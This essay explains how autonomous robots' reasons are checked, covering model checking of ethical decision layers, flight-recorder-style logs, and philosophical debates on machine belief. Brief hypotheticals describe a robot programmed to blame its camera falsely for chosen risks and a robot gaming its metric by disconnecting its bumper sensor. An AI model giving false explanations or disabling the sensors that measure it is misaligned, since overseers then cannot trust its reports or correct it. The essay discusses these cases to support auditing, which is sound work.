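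Trust also depends on whether a failure is explained as an error or a choice. In an experiment that Kox (2025) reports, the error explanation restored people's trust in their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the choice explanation restored only their trust in its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

The bump caused by the frozen camera was an error. If a builder accepts any risk under 5% and the robot bumps into someone on one trip in 25, or 4% of trips, those bumps result from the builder's choice. Kox's finding gives the builder a motive to program the robot to blame its camera in both cases. The care home could catch this only by comparing the robot's answers with a record of what its program did.

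## Checking that the robot acts for the reasons it gives

"The camera reported nobody" is the care-home robot's reason for taking the short corridor only if that report affected its choice. An engineer could test this by sending the robot on many trips, but would probably never try every combination of beliefs it might have. Model checking, which automatically searches all possible runs of a program, can check them all if the part of the program that makes the choice is small.

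### Right reasons rather than right results

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, argue that nobody can prove a robot's actions will turn out well, because no model of the real world is exact. Engineers can prove something narrower, that the program never chooses what it believes will end badly:

BEL(φ → ◇bad) → ¬INTEND(φ)

In words, if the agent believes that φ will eventually lead to something bad, it doesn't intend φ. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) describe the aim as showing that a robot's actions "are taken for the right reasons". The reasons here are motivating reasons, so they may include false beliefs. The robot would pass this test on the trip with the frozen camera, but would fail it if it drove on after detecting a resident.

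Fisher and colleagues compare this with how we judge people. We usually call someone's behaviour safe if they considered the information they had and competently chose the safest option. When regulators certify an aircraft, they generally assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe, but they can examine a program's choices in detail. Checking how accurate the program's beliefs are requires other methods.

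### Trying every combination of beliefs

Suppose a simpler care-home robot has three yes-or-no beliefs: whether someone is in the short corridor, whether someone is in the long one, and whether a nurse is on duty. It takes the short corridor if it believes that corridor is clear, and otherwise takes the long one. We want to check that it never enters a corridor it believes is occupied when it believes there is a safer way to deliver the medicine. Its beliefs can combine in eight ways.

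| Short corridor | Long corridor | Nurse on duty | Combinations | Choice | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear or occupied | Yes or no | 4 | Short corridor | Yes |
| Occupied | Clear | Yes or no | 2 | Long corridor | Yes |
| Occupied | Occupied | No | 1 | Long corridor | Yes, there is no safer way |
| Occupied | Occupied | Yes | 1 | Long corridor | No, it could go to the nurse |

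If both corridors are rarely busy at once, a tester could easily miss the last row. A model checker reports it as a counterexample, and the programmer can add a rule for it.

The same check would expose the test setting that always sends the robot down the short corridor, because the robot would go that way even when it believed that only the long corridor was clear. But the check would miss the setting if it were in code that the checker didn't run, such as the code that drives the wheels.

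To check a real robot, engineers replace its surroundings with code that supplies or withholds each possible sensor report, and the checker follows every branch. Fisher and colleagues proved that whenever a rescue robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The robot could still miss someone under rubble and wrongly believe the area is empty. Failed proofs can also reveal faults. While trying to prove that a satellite would always return to its path, the team found that a new order arriving at the wrong moment could make it try to go to two places at once.

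These examples use the BDI language Gwendolen and a checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), AJPF can directly check the code that a Gwendolen agent will run, so nobody has to build a separate model of it.

### An ethical layer with four modules

Bremner and colleagues applied model checking to a physical robot with an ethical layer. The layer sits between the software that proposes tasks and the software that turns a task into movements, and it has four modules.

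The simulation module predicts the result of each proposed task. It estimates where a person is going by extending their line of travel to the nearest object. It assumes that the person doesn't know which objects are dangerous and will stop if the robot comes within half a metre. The decision module compares the predictions. If every proposed task leaves the person too close to danger, it calls the planner module, which generates three points where the robot could block the person's path: the earliest point the robot can reach in time and two points further along. The simulation module tests these too, and the decision module chooses from all the options. A recorder logs what the other three modules do.

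Without the planner, the layer could only choose among tasks the robot was already considering. If the robot was deciding between two destinations, the layer could not choose to have it step in front of someone.

The decision module ranks tasks by Asimov's three laws, which Bremner and colleagues chose because the laws are simple and well known, not because they think them adequate. The module prefers the task that keeps the person further from danger. If two tasks are equal, it prefers the one that gets the robot closer to an objective a person has ordered, and after that the one that keeps the robot further from danger. If tasks are still tied and the person is far from danger, it prefers the one that lets the robot wait longer at the meeting point, which allows for errors in the robot's predictions. If the person is close to danger, it prefers the one with the shorter walk, because the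 robot might fall over.

Tasks also count as equal if both are good enough. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, a task that leaves the person 1.6 metres from danger ranks equally with one that leaves them 2.4 metres away, but 1.4 metres still ranks above 1.2.

Bremner and colleagues dropped an earlier design that combined everything into one score, because people found the scores hard to interpret and arbitrary numbers create too many cases for a model checker. A builder who wants to check a robot with a model checker has a reason to avoid weights such as 100 points per bump.

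### Five experiments with two robots

The experiments used two small humanoid NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. Object A counted as dangerous and object B as safe. One robot had the ethical layer, and the other played the person, walking straight to its target unless the first robot got too close. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres per second, twice as fast as the "person", and compared its options about once a second.

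| Experiment | The "person" | The robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | A, its own objective | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stood still | A, on the person's orders | Went to A |
| Saving the person | Walked towards A | B, its own objective | Blocked the person, then went to B |
| Saving and obeying | Walked towards A | A, on the person's orders | Blocked the person, then went to A |
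| Saving with tie-breaks | Walked towards A | B, its own objective | Blocked the person closer to A, then went to B |

The first two experiments give the clearest evidence about the robot's reasons. They differ only in whether the person gave the order, and this changed where the robot went. They also show that the robot's own objective had no effect, since the module uses an objective only if a person has ordered it.

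In the third experiment, the robot had five options: A, B and three meeting points. Two of the meeting points kept the person more than 1.5 metres from danger, and the robot chose the one that was safer for itself. It arrived later than predicted and met the person from the side, but the person still stopped.

The fifth experiment enabled the tie-breaks for the first time and lowered the danger thresholds to 1 metre. The robot chose the later meeting point because it could wait there longer, and this time it met the person directly on their path. The lower thresholds probably mattered as much as the tie-break. At 1.5 metres, the robot had chosen between the same two meeting points based on its own safety, so it would not have needed a tie-break.

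Bremner and colleagues show one trial of each experiment and describe it as representative of several. They don't report how often the robot succeeded, so the trials show that it can act as intended but not how reliably. The "person" was also much easier to protect than a care-home resident, who might change direction or walk round the robot.

### What the proof covers

The model checking covered only the decision module, for which Bremner and colleagues proved one property for each law. First, if the robot has chosen a task, no alternative is significantly safer for the person. Second, if an alternative would have served the person's order better, the robot rejected it because it was more dangerous for the person. Third, if an alternative would have been safer for the robot, it would have served the order less well or been more dangerous for the person.

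The number of cases grows quickly with the number of tasks. For two tasks, each of the three main comparisons has three possible results, since either task may be better or they may be equal. The tie-break has two results, and the person may or may not be close to danger, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, and there are 54 possible sets of comparison results for each pair, so there are 54³ × 2 = 314,928 combinations.

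| | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |
| Time for each property | 43 to 52 seconds | 64 to 76 hours |
| Extra assumption | None | Comparisons never go round in a circle |

These times are for a four-core desktop computer. Bremner and colleagues stopped their first attempt with three tasks after a week. They then excluded circular results, in which the first task beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. This exclusion is reasonable for distances, and they give informal proofs to support it. If a circular result did occur, no task would be best and the robot would choose nothing. They suggest that a monitor could check for broken assumptions while the robot is running.

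In three of the experiments, the robot compared five tasks, more than the checker was ever run on. The result should still hold, because each property concerns only two tasks and the program chooses a task only if it beats every other. This argument has only been made on paper, but software such as Lean can check general arguments of this kind, and *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) suggests using it when there are too many cases to search. Another option is to keep the decision program small. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told Muehlhauser that rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but the methods of proof don't scale so well.

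The proof also covers only cases where a person has given the robot an order, as in two of the five experiments. It applies to a Java model that software generated from the robot's Python code, so a translation error could invalidate it. Bremner and colleagues recommend building a checker that works on Python directly.

More importantly, the proof assumes the comparisons between tasks, which depend on the thresholds. With a threshold of zero, every task would count as safe enough for the person, and the proof would still succeed. Choosing a threshold of 1.5 metres was therefore an ethical decision that the proof doesn't cover. It doesn't cover the planner's suggestions either. The programmers wrote the planner's method by hand for this arena, and if the three suggested meeting points were all bad, the robot would correctly choose the best of them and still fail to protect the person.

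### A ranking in place of goals

The decision module has beliefs and rules. The programming library that Bremner and colleagues wrote can also store goals, but they didn't use any because the module isn't designed to achieve a particular outcome. The order of its comparisons encodes its principles.

This ranking counts as a desire under List's definition, which allows a desire to be a ranking of states. Direction of fit also supports calling it a desire, because when the person walks towards the dangerous object, the ranking stays the same and the robot changes where the person goes, without being told to. It would be harder to call the ranking a desire if the robot used it only to reject tasks, since it would then never cause the robot to start moving.

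However, the program has no entry for "people are to be kept safe" from which it could work out new ways to protect them. It can only try the three kinds of meeting point its programmers provided. Nobody could teach it an exception by talking to it either, because the principle is part of the code, not an entry the program can revise. The ethical layer as a whole seems to have a desire in the functional sense, while the decision module on its own seems to have only preferences among the options it receives.

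### Correct choices that still fail

Dennis and colleagues had checked a simpler ethical robot in 2015, the one that wavered between two other robots heading for a hole. They rebuilt its decision program by hand in Java and checked it with four possible actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. They proved that the program selected an action it predicted would leave a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action.

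They also checked the program together with a simple environment, a five-by-five grid, and could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach.

| | Physical robots | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human saved | About 58% of runs | Always |
| Both humans saved | 9% of runs | 28% |

The grid's figures were wrong partly because the robot could reach any square in one move. The proof about its choices still held because it didn't depend on the grid.

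A program can also follow its principles perfectly when the principles are wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, acknowledge that the proof for the NAO robot didn't show that its ranking matched the values of the people affected. Dennis and Fisher also give an example in which those people could easily have approved a bad ranking, so their approval wouldn't guarantee a good one.

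The example is a smart home that uses the doctrine of double effect. During a fire at night, people need light to find their way out. The designers had scored having the lights on as −1, because it uses electricity, and people's safety as +10. Turning on the lights was therefore a bad means to a good end, which the doctrine forbids, so the house did not evacuate anyone. The designers didn't expect this, and at first they couldn't agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of having the lights on, which the doctrine allows.

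Dennis and Fisher conclude that engineers should check particular situations as well as general rules. They tried to prove that the house always evacuates people in a fire, by day or night.

### Choices that come too late

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used AJPF for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. A BDI program with a single plan has to stop the robot immediately if an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. AJPF can't express time limits, so they proved this weaker property, in which □ means "always":

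□(BEL(*too close*) → ◇BEL(*stopped*))

The property is that whenever the program believes the robot is too close, it will eventually believe the robot has stopped. A robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy this. So would one with broken brakes, because the plan adds the belief "stopped" after sending the command to stop, without waiting for a sensor to confirm it. The published extract of the test code also supplies "stopped" at random but never "too close". If the full code never supplies "too close" either, the property holds trivially, because the program never believes the robot is too close.

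Benjumea and colleagues also used another tool to prove that, in a model of the software that passes commands to the wheels, a request to stop replaces every speed command with zero. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. They warn that stopping isn't always safe, for example if the robot stops next to a hazard.

Simulation can test timing more directly. In *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) connected a BDI language to a simulator so that the same agent code runs in both the simulation and the final system. In their example, 16 simulated drones have to stay evenly spaced in a circle around a moving leader. They ran each version 100 times.

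| How the simulation treats time | Result at one cycle per second |
|---|---|
| All drones complete a cycle before any starts the next | Kept the formation |
| Each drone's cycle is separate, but nothing can happen during it | Kept the formation if the cycles were regular |
| Sensing, deliberating and acting are separate steps | Lost the formation |

In the most detailed version, the leader could move while another drone was still deliberating, and the drones needed two cycles per second to cope. When Baiardi and colleagues ran the same code outside the simulator, as parallel processes on a desktop computer, the errors resembled those of the detailed version. They deliberately wrote a simple program that depended on the drones staying in sync, so the example shows that a coarse simulation can hide a fault, but it doesn't show how often this happens. They didn't test the program on real drones.

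The care-home robot could choose the short corridor for good reasons and enter it just after a resident had stepped in. A detailed simulation might reveal this problem, which a check of the robot's choices would miss. But a simulation only samples the possible runs, so a fault that occurs in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 simulated runs.

### A record of each decision

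Proofs and simulations show what a program would do, but to find out why a robot made a particular trip, an investigator needs a record from the time. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for a robot version of an aircraft's flight recorder, which securely stores sensor and motor data along with the robot's decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) calls it crucial to also record the internal state of the part that makes ethical choices.

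In each cycle, the recorder that Bremner and colleagues built stores the robot's beliefs, the rule it applied, the options with their predicted results, and the comparisons that decided between them. If the robot says that it blocked someone because they were heading for danger, an investigator can use this record to check whether the robot believed this at the time and whether the belief decided the comparison.

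How long a record the robot should keep depends on the fault. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while some car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds, which wouldn't cover one of the care-home robot's 2-minute trips. Even a complete log of one trip might not reveal a frozen camera, because the fault becomes obvious only when the same picture appears on many trips. But keeping weeks of pictures would seriously intrude on residents' privacy, an issue *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* leaves to further research. The robot could instead store a short code calculated from each picture. Identical codes would reveal that the camera had frozen without showing anyone's face.

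### What to ask for

A manager who has to decide whether to trust the care-home robot's answers could ask for evidence about each way they might mislead.

| Possible fault | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A test setting chooses the route | A check that covers everything from the decision to the wheels, or a log in which the robot didn't take the winning route |
| The robot makes up its answer afterwards | A comparison of the answer with the log from the time of the choice |
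| The camera has frozen | Picture codes from many trips |
| The risk limit is too high | A list of thresholds that says who chose each one and why |
| The principles have an unwanted result | Checks of particular situations, such as a fire at night |
| The robot decides too slowly | A simulation with separate steps for sensing, deliberating and acting |

If the builder offers a proof, the manager should also ask which inputs the checker tried, what it assumed, and what the property means in plain English. Someone other than the builder should then compare the English with the formula. The two can easily differ, as they do in the paper by Bremner and colleagues. In the text, a symbol between two tasks means that the first is better, but in the formal definition it means that the first is worse. This is probably a mistake in the paper and not in the program. But if a builder made the same mistake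 in the property being checked, the checker could approve a robot that always chose the more dangerous task.

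## Deciding whether a machine really has beliefs and desires

A model checker can prove that a program never intends anything it believes will end badly. In such a proof, "believes" means only that a statement is in the program's belief base. A care-home manager could accept the proof and still deny that the robot believes anything, because a filing cabinet also holds letters without believing them. People who disagree about this usually agree about how the machine works, but not about what a stored state has to do, or what else has to be true of the machine, for the state to count as a belief.

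### What the name of an entry proves

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned AI researchers against being impressed by their own labels. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they needed to show. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's remedy of calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still thinks it understands. *Truly Part of You* gives another of McDermott's examples, a program that links the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. If a programmer renames the second symbol G1073, the program no longer seems to contain a fact about happiness.

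The same test works on the care-home robot. Suppose an engineer takes the entry for the chance that someone is in the short corridor and renames it G0034 throughout the program. The robot drives exactly as before, so the old name had no effect on its behaviour. G0034 still rises from 20% to 69% when the camera reports a person, and the robot still chooses its route accordingly. From this, an engineer who had never seen the old name could work out what the entry stood for. McDermott's test therefore shows that evidence of beliefs has to come from how an entry changes and what it affects, not that programs lack beliefs.

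### A thermostat with three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to very simple machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the phrase's structure belongs to our language, not the thermostat.

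McCarthy admits that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat, and that the example is partly a provocation. The vocabulary is more helpful when something breaks. The upstairs of his house once became too hot. One possible explanation was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold, and another was that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. The actual cause was that a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Each explanation would have sent the plumber to a different part of the system.

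This way of talking is useful even to someone who has the complete program. Simulating the program and its surroundings might be far too slow, and no finite number of simulations would establish a general claim about it. An engineer can also find a fault by identifying a false belief and then looking for its cause. After the bump in the short corridor, for example, the engineer could start with the robot's false belief that the corridor was almost certainly empty and trace that belief to the frozen camera.

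However, a description can be useful without being true, and the thermostat may not meet McCarthy's own condition for legitimacy. Someone who believes that a room is too cold might close a window, put on a sweater or complain to the landlord. The thermostat can only signal the furnace, so the same words tell us much less about it. McCarthy's answer is to ascribe mental qualities one at a time and to ignore objections that a machine can't have one unless it also does X. That is sensible for an engineer, but it doesn't settle how much we can take away from a belief before it stops being a belief.

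McCarthy gives criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The beliefs should change reasonably in response to observations and be mostly consistent, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe as few beliefs as possible, so we ascribe none to a stone. McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message, because more than one set of beliefs fits it. McCarthy suggests a second set, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and can't say which set is better. We have much more evidence for the care-home robot, because the beliefs we ascribe to it have to fit all its routes, waits and requests for help.

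### Predicting a machine as a rational agent

Daniel Dennett made prediction the test of belief. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

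Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can reliably and abundantly predict in this last way is a believer in the fullest sense. Whether the strategy works is an objective matter. Astrology is also a strategy for predicting people, but it fails. The care-home staff can use the intentional stance without reading the robot's program. They can predict that it will avoid the short corridor after detecting someone there and look for another route if a door is locked.

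One objection to the intentional stance is that it works too easily. We can predict a lectern perfectly by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, Dennett answers that a believer is something we *need* the stance to predict, and we can predict a lectern just as well with physics. But a Martian scientist clever enough to predict people by physics alone wouldn't need the stance for us either, so we would be believers for one another but not for the Martian.

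Dennett replies that the Martian would be missing something real. Someone who overhears a phone call can predict that a man will bring his boss home to dinner, whichever road they take and wherever they stop for wine. The Martian could calculate every movement and still be amazed that such a simple prediction came true. In a passage quoted in *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that these patterns in human affairs hold despite physical variations that might as well be random, and that we describe the patterns in terms of beliefs and desires.

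In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) thinks this reply should be a formal requirement. Under his "unity condition", we may ascribe beliefs and desires only if they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Imagine a sea creature that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus produces one movement, so we gain nothing by saying that it wants food. But if an animal gets food by many different movements, in response to many different sights and smells, the episodes may share only a tendency to bring it food.

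A thermostat fails this condition because a single rule about temperature covers everything it does. The care-home robot does better because it may drive down either corridor, wait for someone to move or hand the medicine to a nurse, all as ways of getting the medicine to the resident. McCarthy partly answers the objection to thermostats by pointing out that they measure temperature by many different mechanisms, and the three beliefs describe what those mechanisms have in common. That is a reason to use the vocabulary for thermostats as a class, but it doesn't make any one of them more versatile.

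List accepts Dennett's method for identifying agents but not as a definition of agency. If we can explain a system well from the intentional stance, that is evidence that it really is an agent, just as the success of theories about gravity is evidence that gravity exists. List compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

The difference matters if the evidence is misleading. Suppose a technician secretly controls the care-home robot from another room. Staff could predict the robot's behaviour very well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but those beliefs and desires would be the technician's. List can say that the staff had good evidence and drew a false conclusion. Dennett would have to say that the believer they were predicting was the robot and the technician together, which is possible but less natural.

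Critics may also object that a robot is only running a program. List replies that a human being is also a physical system in which neurons fire, and that people still vote or go to work for reasons. Similarly, a description of the robot's program and a description of its beliefs can both be correct.

### Three questions for three machines

Observing a machine in normal use is often not enough to show which description fits it. McCarthy would call an output a deliberate action only if the output would have been different if the machine's intentions were different. List similarly says that a state is the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without the state, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. Both definitions suggest changing the machine's intention or state and checking whether its action changes.

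The table does this for the thermostat, the blue-minimizing robot and the care-home robot. The writer Scott Alexander imagined the blue-minimizing robot, which fires a laser whenever its camera image is blue enough.

| Question | Thermostat | Blue-minimizing robot | Care-home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if someone corrects its information? | It responds only to a new temperature reading | It goes on firing at anything that looks blue | It changes route when the camera reports a person |
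| What if its usual means fail? | It goes on sending the same signal | It goes on firing | It tries the other corridor or a nurse |
| What if someone changes a stored state? | A new setting changes when the heat comes on | A new threshold changes what it fires at | A new estimate or penalty can change its route |

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a grey projector displays a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, with no effect, every time it enters the room. Alexander then gives the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence and teaches the module how projectors work, but the robot still fires at the hologram. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it fires at yellow objects instead, even though the module knows they are yellow. Alexander concludes that the robot executes a behaviour and has no goal of reducing blue, which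 was the goal of whoever commissioned it.

McCarthy might still ascribe a belief such as "there is something blue here" to this robot, because that could help someone repair the camera. Adding a desire for fewer blue objects would be misleading, because anyone who used that desire to predict the robot's behaviour would wrongly expect it to destroy the projector.

The thermostat does slightly better, since its setting works like a target and the room's temperature affects what it does next. But it has no other way to respond when the valve sticks. McCarthy's household solved this by turning off the whole system, letting the house cool and then letting both floors warm up together. The heating system was physically capable of doing this, but nothing in it represented the failure or the solution.

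Changing a stored state is a weak test by itself, because changing almost any line of a program will alter its behaviour. The result is informative only if the change has the effects we would expect from the state's supposed content. Suppose an engineer halves the care-home robot's penalty for a bump, from 100 points to 50. Before any camera report, the average penalty is then 2 points for the short corridor and 2.5 for the long one, so the robot switches to the short one, as we would expect of an agent that now minds bumps less. If the hidden test setting were on, however, the change would have no effect.

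The care-home robot can also fail the test of whether new evidence corrects its estimates. While its camera is frozen, it keeps estimating a 2.7% chance that someone is in the corridor, and a nurse's warning won't change that if the program doesn't accept spoken reports. People also hold on to beliefs despite the evidence, so one such failure doesn't show that the robot has no beliefs. But if nothing could ever change the estimate, there would be little reason to call it a belief.

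### Real representations and unity of purpose

A reader's comment on Alexander's essay describes a second robot that normally behaves just like the first but models the world as a grid of coloured cells. It predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and it ranks worlds with fewer blue cells higher. An observer who saw only the laser couldn't tell the two robots apart. But if an engineer changed the second robot's stored prediction so that it expected shooting to have no effect, it would have no reason to fire. The engineer couldn't make the same change to the first robot, because it stores no such prediction.

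Instrumentalists hold that a system such as a robot has representations if its behaviour shows the right pattern, while realists look for actual internal states that the system uses in its calculations. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea doesn't argue for either view, but points out that realists have left out the need for coherent behaviour. Anyone who ascribes goals based on a pattern in behaviour has already found some coherence there, whereas a realist could find many genuine internal representations in a system whose actions undermine one another.

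Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends. To achieve either goal reliably, the person has to weigh the two fairly consistently. Someone who put food first at one moment and respect first at the next would keep undoing their own efforts. Shea therefore thinks that an agent needs mechanisms for coherence, especially as its ways of pursuing goals become more complex.

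Suppose the care-home robot has two route planners, one that sets the penalty for a bump at 100 points and one that sets it at 10. The first planner prefers the long corridor, which has an expected penalty of 3 points against 4 for the short one. The second prefers the short corridor, at 0.4 points against 2.1. If control passes back and forth between them, the robot will waver between the two routes. Both planners use real representations of people and corridors, but the robot as a whole isn't pursuing anything very effectively. It would have more unity of purpose if both planners used the same penalties.

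A thermostat is perfectly coherent because it has only one goal, so coherence can't be sufficient for agency. Shea notes that people are often substantially incoherent, so coherence can't be all or nothing. Shea treats coherence as one dimension along which systems can be more or less like agents.

It can also be unclear what a robot's representations are of. The second blue-minimizing robot might want fewer blue things in the world or only fewer blue cells in its grid. Either desire would normally make it shoot, but only the desire about the grid would give it a reason to blind its own camera if it could. The care-home robot's builder faces the same problem in practice, since a robot that minimised *recorded* bumps could do well by disconnecting its bumper sensor.

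### Whether the meanings are borrowed

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a program's symbols have meaning only for the people who write or use the program. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the rules to work out which Chinese characters to send back. The people outside might think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle thought that a computer running a program also follows rules for handling symbols without understanding them. By this argument, the entry in the care-home robot's program is about a corridor only because its programmers and users interpret it that way.

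Searle anticipated the reply that a robot, unlike the room, has contact with the things its symbols stand for. He answered that some of the characters reaching the person could come from a camera, and some that the person sends out could control motors, but the person would still have no idea what they meant. Searle's critics respond that the person corresponds only to the robot's processor, and nobody says that the processor has beliefs. List similarly says that free will belongs to a human being, not to the brain as a physical organ.

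McDermott's renaming also helps show that nobody has to interpret the entry for it to affect what the robot does. If everyone who knew what the entry's name stood for left the care home, the value of G0034 would still rise when the camera detected someone in the corridor, and the robot would still go the other way.

This reply is weaker for a thermostat. Dennett points out that the same controller, connected to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing inside it ties its three states to temperature. As a machine takes in more kinds of information and can do more with it, it becomes harder to repurpose in this way without rebuilding it. The care-home robot's map has to agree with its camera images and with how far its wheels have turned, so the map would fit very little besides that building. Dennett thinks there is no exact point at which a machine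 starts to really represent the world.

Searle's argument is harder to answer when a belief is false. The robot's estimate of 2.7% was misleading because it was supposed to reflect the state of the corridor. If it had only been supposed to reflect the latest picture, nothing would have been wrong with it. The natural explanation is that the builder put the entry there to help the robot avoid people, so the standard for calling it wrong comes from the builder.

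According to Bennett, Dennett accepts that a machine has particular beliefs and desires only because of what its owners want it for. But Dennett thinks the same is true of animals, including people, with natural selection in place of an owner. Bennett disagrees, because people ascribed thoughts to animals for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution. For Bennett, a creature's beliefs and desires depend on how it behaves, or would behave, in different surroundings.

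If Dennett is right, borrowed standards don't distinguish robots from us, and if Bennett is right, a robot may not need to borrow them at all. Searle's position requires human thoughts to have a kind of meaning that depends on neither history nor behaviour, and many philosophers doubt that such meaning exists. Even if robots borrow their standards, the entry still guides the robot and is still wrong when the corridor is occupied.

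### Language, error and reflection

Donald Davidson thought that only a creature with the concept of belief could have beliefs, and that having this concept requires understanding that a belief may be false. In his example, someone believes there is a coin in their pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. The person is surprised, which for Davidson involves realising that the earlier belief was wrong. He argued that we get this idea of a truth independent of ourselves by talking with other people about a shared world, but admitted that he did not know how to prove this was the only way to get it.

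Neither the thermostat nor the blue-minimizing robot comes close to meeting this condition. The care-home robot raises its estimate from 2.7% after the camera reports a person, but it can do this without recognising that the old estimate was wrong. Some robots come closer, because they compare what they expected with what they observe and look for the cause of any mismatch. A programmer could also make the robot store the sentence "my earlier belief was false". McDermott's warning would apply to that sentence unless it had some effect, such as making the robot rely less on the camera that had caused the error.

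Even a robot that did this might not satisfy Davidson, but his condition is so strict that it implies babies and dogs have no beliefs. Dennett thinks philosophers give too much weight to the beliefs we put into words. Without language, nobody could want exactly a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy, but a creature without language can still want food. Dennett regards beliefs and desires that resemble sentences as special cases, which may be poor models for the rest. Davidson's argument may therefore identify a sophisticated kind of belief, one that a thinker can question, without showing that there is no simpler kind.

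In *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, Herlinde Pauer-Studer objects to List and Pettit's example of a robot that sets bottles upright. Pauer-Studer accepts that beliefs and desires describe the causal mechanism of action, and that an account of the robot's internal functions explains its movements, but argues that an agent must also consider whether it has a reason to act on a desire. The robot can't do this because its program fixes how it turns its states into movements. People and organisations can choose how to make decisions, in light of principles they accept as their own. Pauer-Studer concludes that the robot is not an agent in the full sense and has beliefs and desires only metaphorically.

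The care-home robot can reject a route because of the principle against bumps, but it can't evaluate whether 100 points is the right penalty. A builder could add a second program that checked the penalties against a further standard, but the robot would then apply that standard without evaluating it. A nurse, by contrast, might decide after a bad week that the home puts too much emphasis on speed.

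Pauer-Studer's argument gives good grounds for denying that the robot is an agent in this demanding sense, but weaker grounds for saying that its beliefs are metaphorical. A toddler may reach for a cup because she wants juice and thinks there is some in it, long before she can ask whether she has a good reason to drink it. If her belief and desire are real, then beliefs and desires don't require reflection.

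There is therefore a good case that the care-home robot has beliefs and desires in the functional sense. The thermostat is a borderline case at best, and the blue-minimizing robot has no desire to reduce blue. Davidson and Pauer-Studer could accept these descriptions of the machines and still want to reserve the words "belief" and "desire" for something more than functional states.

### What people ascribe to machines

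People often describe things that clearly lack minds as having beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants watched simple shapes move about and described pursuit, conflict and fear. One explanation is that our ancestors lost little by mistaking a windblown bush for a predator, but could be killed if they made the opposite mistake.

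Culture also affects how people ascribe thought and emotion to robots. Spatola and colleagues, whose work the review describes, showed people examples of humans interacting with robots and asked how plausible various interpretations were. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects can have spirits, were more inclined to ascribe thought to the robots but not emotion. Among Western participants, it was the other way round.

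Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether watching a video could change the mental capacities people attribute to language models. They assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos lasted under five minutes and presented language models as machines, tools or companions, which roughly correspond to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

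| Capacities | Average rating after the companion video | Average rating in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
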